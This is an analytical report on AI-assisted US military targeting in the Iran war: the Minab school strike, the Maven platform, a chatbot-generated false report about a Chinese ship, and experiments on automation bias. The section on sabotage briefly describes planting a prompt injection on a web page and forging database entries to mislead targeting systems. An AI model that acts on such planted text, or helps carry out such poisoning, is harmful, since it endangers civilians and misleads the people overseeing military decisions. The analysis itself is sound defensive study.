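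The New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But Bloomberg reported that images from 2018 already showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. Either the officials' images were older than the ones Bloomberg described, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it.

#### The overridden warnings

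CNN reported in July that both the Pentagon's old targeting database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS, contained warnings that some records were out of date. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. According to Straight Arrow News, two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. A White House official replied that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

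Analysts had tried to update the records before the war but ran out of time. They reportedly began with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed sites largely unverified (Aydogan, 2026). This order was reasonable for a force worried about Iranian missiles, since launchers can move overnight. But a building's use can also change, and a coordinate check would not reveal that.

It isn't clear how informative the warnings were. If most of the old records carried one, a commander would learn little from seeing another. For example, if 400 of 1,000 targets had a warning and four of those 400 targets were wrong, a commander who overrode every warning would be right 99% of the time but would still approve four mistaken strikes.

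The warnings may also matter legally. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do this and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another on the same day amounted to war crimes. Just Security was more doubtful that a war-crimes prosecution could succeed, because it would have to show intent. Holding commanders responsible would be difficult without evidence that they had been specifically warned about the misclassification. The alerts that CNN described would not provide that evidence, because they were about the age of records and did not identify one of the buildings as a school.

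### Maven's part in the strike

Albergotti's sources, who blame people for the strike, told him that human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for one at Minab. He also thinks AI probably would not have made the mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

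Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. The school, still labelled as an IRGC site, went through Maven with other locations and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that some people at Central Command trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Free Press Journal reported that people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but said that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises.

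After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This suggests that the check some users were relying on in February either didn't exist or was much weaker than they thought. The change isn't an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as specified.

These accounts can all be true. People assigned the wrong label, left the correction in another system and overrode the warnings. Maven then presented the result alongside hundreds of sound targets. Just Security writes that AI may not have created the error but could have "laundered" it by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. It is not known whether that happened. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's inquiry had been effectively complete for months, but the Pentagon had still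 not published it in late October.

A later experiment suggests that AI might not have spotted the school. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked several models to mark military targets on public satellite images from 2024 and 2025. In those images, a wall separates the school from the base. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. When the researchers said the images came from a video game, the figure was 72%.

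The test was simplified. The researchers sometimes asked for no more than three targets in a scene that contained a real base. The test also measured how well models interpret pictures, whereas much of Albergotti's argument is about information that a simple internet search would have found. The test does not show that any of these models contributed to the strike. But an army that added a language model to Maven as an extra reviewer, and gave it only the pictures, could not count on it to flag a wrong target.

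David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. This matters for responsibility, but it does not show whether that person had a real chance to notice the mistake. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that the person with the final say often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such recommendations.

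### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had staff who looked for schools and clinics near targets, but it cut most of them before the war. About 200 people once worked on reducing civilian harm, roughly 30 of them at a dedicated centre. Former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90% of this work. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News.

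Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, and nobody can know whether a review would have saved the school. One specialist working a 12-hour shift would have had about 43 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten specialists would have had about seven minutes per target, enough time to look at a recent picture but not to research a building's history.

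These specialists could still have caught errors that additional ordinary reviewers might have missed. A military lawyer also checks each target, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the error. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, only about 3% of mistakes would get past all five. If all five relied on the same database entry, close to 50% might get through, because the reviewers would tend to miss the same mistakes. A specialist who starts by asking what civilians do in the area is less likely to repeat the others' mistake, as long as the answer comes from a different source.

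### The Chinese ship

The second error came from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

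An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

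The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Someone reading a chatbot's answer on a screen can see that it came from a chatbot, but someone reading a formatted report can't, unless it includes a note on how the analyst reached the conclusion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship.

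Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

It is unclear why the officials looked again. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the assessment went through before it reached the boarding force. If a rule required the late review, it should catch similar errors in future, but if someone just had a doubt, catching the next error would depend on someone doubting again. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that it is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one.

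Officials told CNN there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before the military acts on it. Different parts of the armed forces and intelligence agencies use different tools and safety standards. One source said this was not an isolated case. The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

The boarding was also unusually easy to stop. It involved one ship, it took time to prepare, and a mistake could have led to a confrontation with China, so senior officials had good reason to ask what the evidence was. They do not give that kind of attention to each building on a list of 1,000 targets.

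### Would the same checks stop sabotage?

The two events show how far false information can travel once it enters a system, though neither is evidence that anyone has poisoned a military platform. At Minab, false information passed through a database, a targeting platform and several layers of approval without an enemy's involvement. An enemy who managed to plant a similar entry could reasonably hope for the same result.

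A forged entry would in one respect be harder to catch than an outdated one. MIDB and MARS could warn that a record was old, but an intruder who edits a record may also give it a new date, which would remove the warning if it depends on the date of the last update. A better safeguard would compare the new entry with earlier versions and require an explanation for changes such as a clinic becoming a barracks. That check would not have helped at Minab, where the problem was that the entry had not changed.

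An enemy may also prefer errors that reviewers never see, such as a real barracks listed as a school. The barracks, like a truck that the vision model missed, would not be among the proposed targets that people check. The inquiry into Minab began because a missile hit the wrong building, but nobody would have a reason to investigate a barracks that was never hit.

The late review of the ship report is more encouraging, but it caught the error because the evidence did not support the chatbot's conclusion. If an enemy had forged the manifest, officials who examined the underlying intelligence would have found a document that agreed with the report. They would have needed independent evidence to expose the forgery, such as records from the port where the ship had loaded.

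A prompt injection would have been easier to detect. If someone had planted text on a public web page instructing the chatbot to describe the cargo as nuclear components, the manifest would still have contradicted the answer, and the same review would probably have caught the error. Checking the original evidence therefore protects well against a manipulated model, but much less well when the evidence itself has been manipulated.

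Even a hoax that officials detect in time can help an enemy. Preparing to board the ship diverted aircraft and armed personnel from other work during a war. A state that wanted to start a quarrel between the United States and China would need reviewers to miss only one such report.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can take two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as the analyst did with the chatbot's answer about the ship. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If officers at Central Command relied on Maven to detect outdated intelligence, Minab involved an omission error.

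In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to report and how often they follow its wrong advice. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, and half of them also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right, which was true. When the computer failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

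In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants control a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures of targets marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one picture again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their decisions. They reversed about two thirds of the decisions that the advice contradicted. Their first decisions were right about 70% of the time and their final decisions only about 50%, which is no better than chance.

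This experiment comes close to what a saboteur would want to know, because the robot gave useless advice that people had no way to check. But the pictures appeared for less than a second, so participants had good reason to doubt their memories. An analyst with a recent satellite picture has better grounds for disagreeing with an AI's advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to automation bias. They tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most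 knowledge and experience.

If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make some of them worse reviewers by moving them from distrust to unjustified confidence. This matters for Maven, which may have gained tens of thousands of users in a year. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may be more inclined to trust them, according to Ynet. This doesn't quite match the experiment, in which the most experienced people were not the most trusting, but people can use a chatbot every day without understanding how it fails.

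Language models may make the problem worse because they explain their answers fluently. Researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using these models spend less and less time checking results, and rely on the model's judgment even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender" (Defense One, 2026).

The participants in the gauge, drone and aircraft experiments were not trained targeting staff, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Professionals might do better, but military experience does not guarantee it. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews had been trained to trust the software. That approach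 suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has only seconds to respond, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

### How much time does a reviewer have?

American forces struck at least 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, which according to CSIS is ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that period, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. Many of the other targets had probably been on lists for years, so people did not necessarily choose all of them that day.

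If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 240 hours between them. For 1,000 targets that comes to

(20 × 12 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

If two people had to check each target separately, each could spend only about seven minutes on it. This calculation is an illustration, because the 20-person cell comes from the Army exercises of 2023 and 2024, and the number of people who reviewed targets in the war is not public. Central Command may have had many more reviewers, and people may have reviewed many of the targets earlier.

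In fourteen minutes, a person can look at a new satellite picture and notice a football field, but probably can't search other agencies' systems for an analyst's note from 2019 or find out who owns a building. If each thorough check took two hours, 20 people would need more than eight days to get through the list.

Maven gives reviewers some of this time. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, said in March that before such technology people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. By that estimate, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would have managed about seven hours of analysis in total. Maven can free most of the other 233 hours, which would allow a far more careful review of each target if the number of targets had not grown.

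Suppose 1% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half the errors. At 100 targets a day, a mistaken strike will happen about every two days. If the volume rises to 1,000 a day, ten targets will be wrong and five mistaken strikes will happen daily. Reviewers would have to catch 95% of the errors to return to one mistaken strike every two days. They would also be seeing about 50 targets per shift, nearly all of them correct, and people learn to stop checking under those conditions.

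It would help to give some targets more review time than others. If 200 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning about old data, the 20 reviewers could spend an hour on each of those and still have three minutes for each of the rest. The school at Minab might then have received an hour of review, if its record carried such a warning and commanders let the reviewers act on it. This approach would work well for outdated records but poorly against a saboteur, because a newly edited entry would not carry the warning and would get only three minutes.

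Some of the time pressure was a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when the attacker chose to start the war. A reviewer may have only minutes to check a launcher that is about to move, but the building in Minab had been in the same place for more than a decade. Spreading the 1,000 targets over four days would have given the same 20 people almost an hour for each target.
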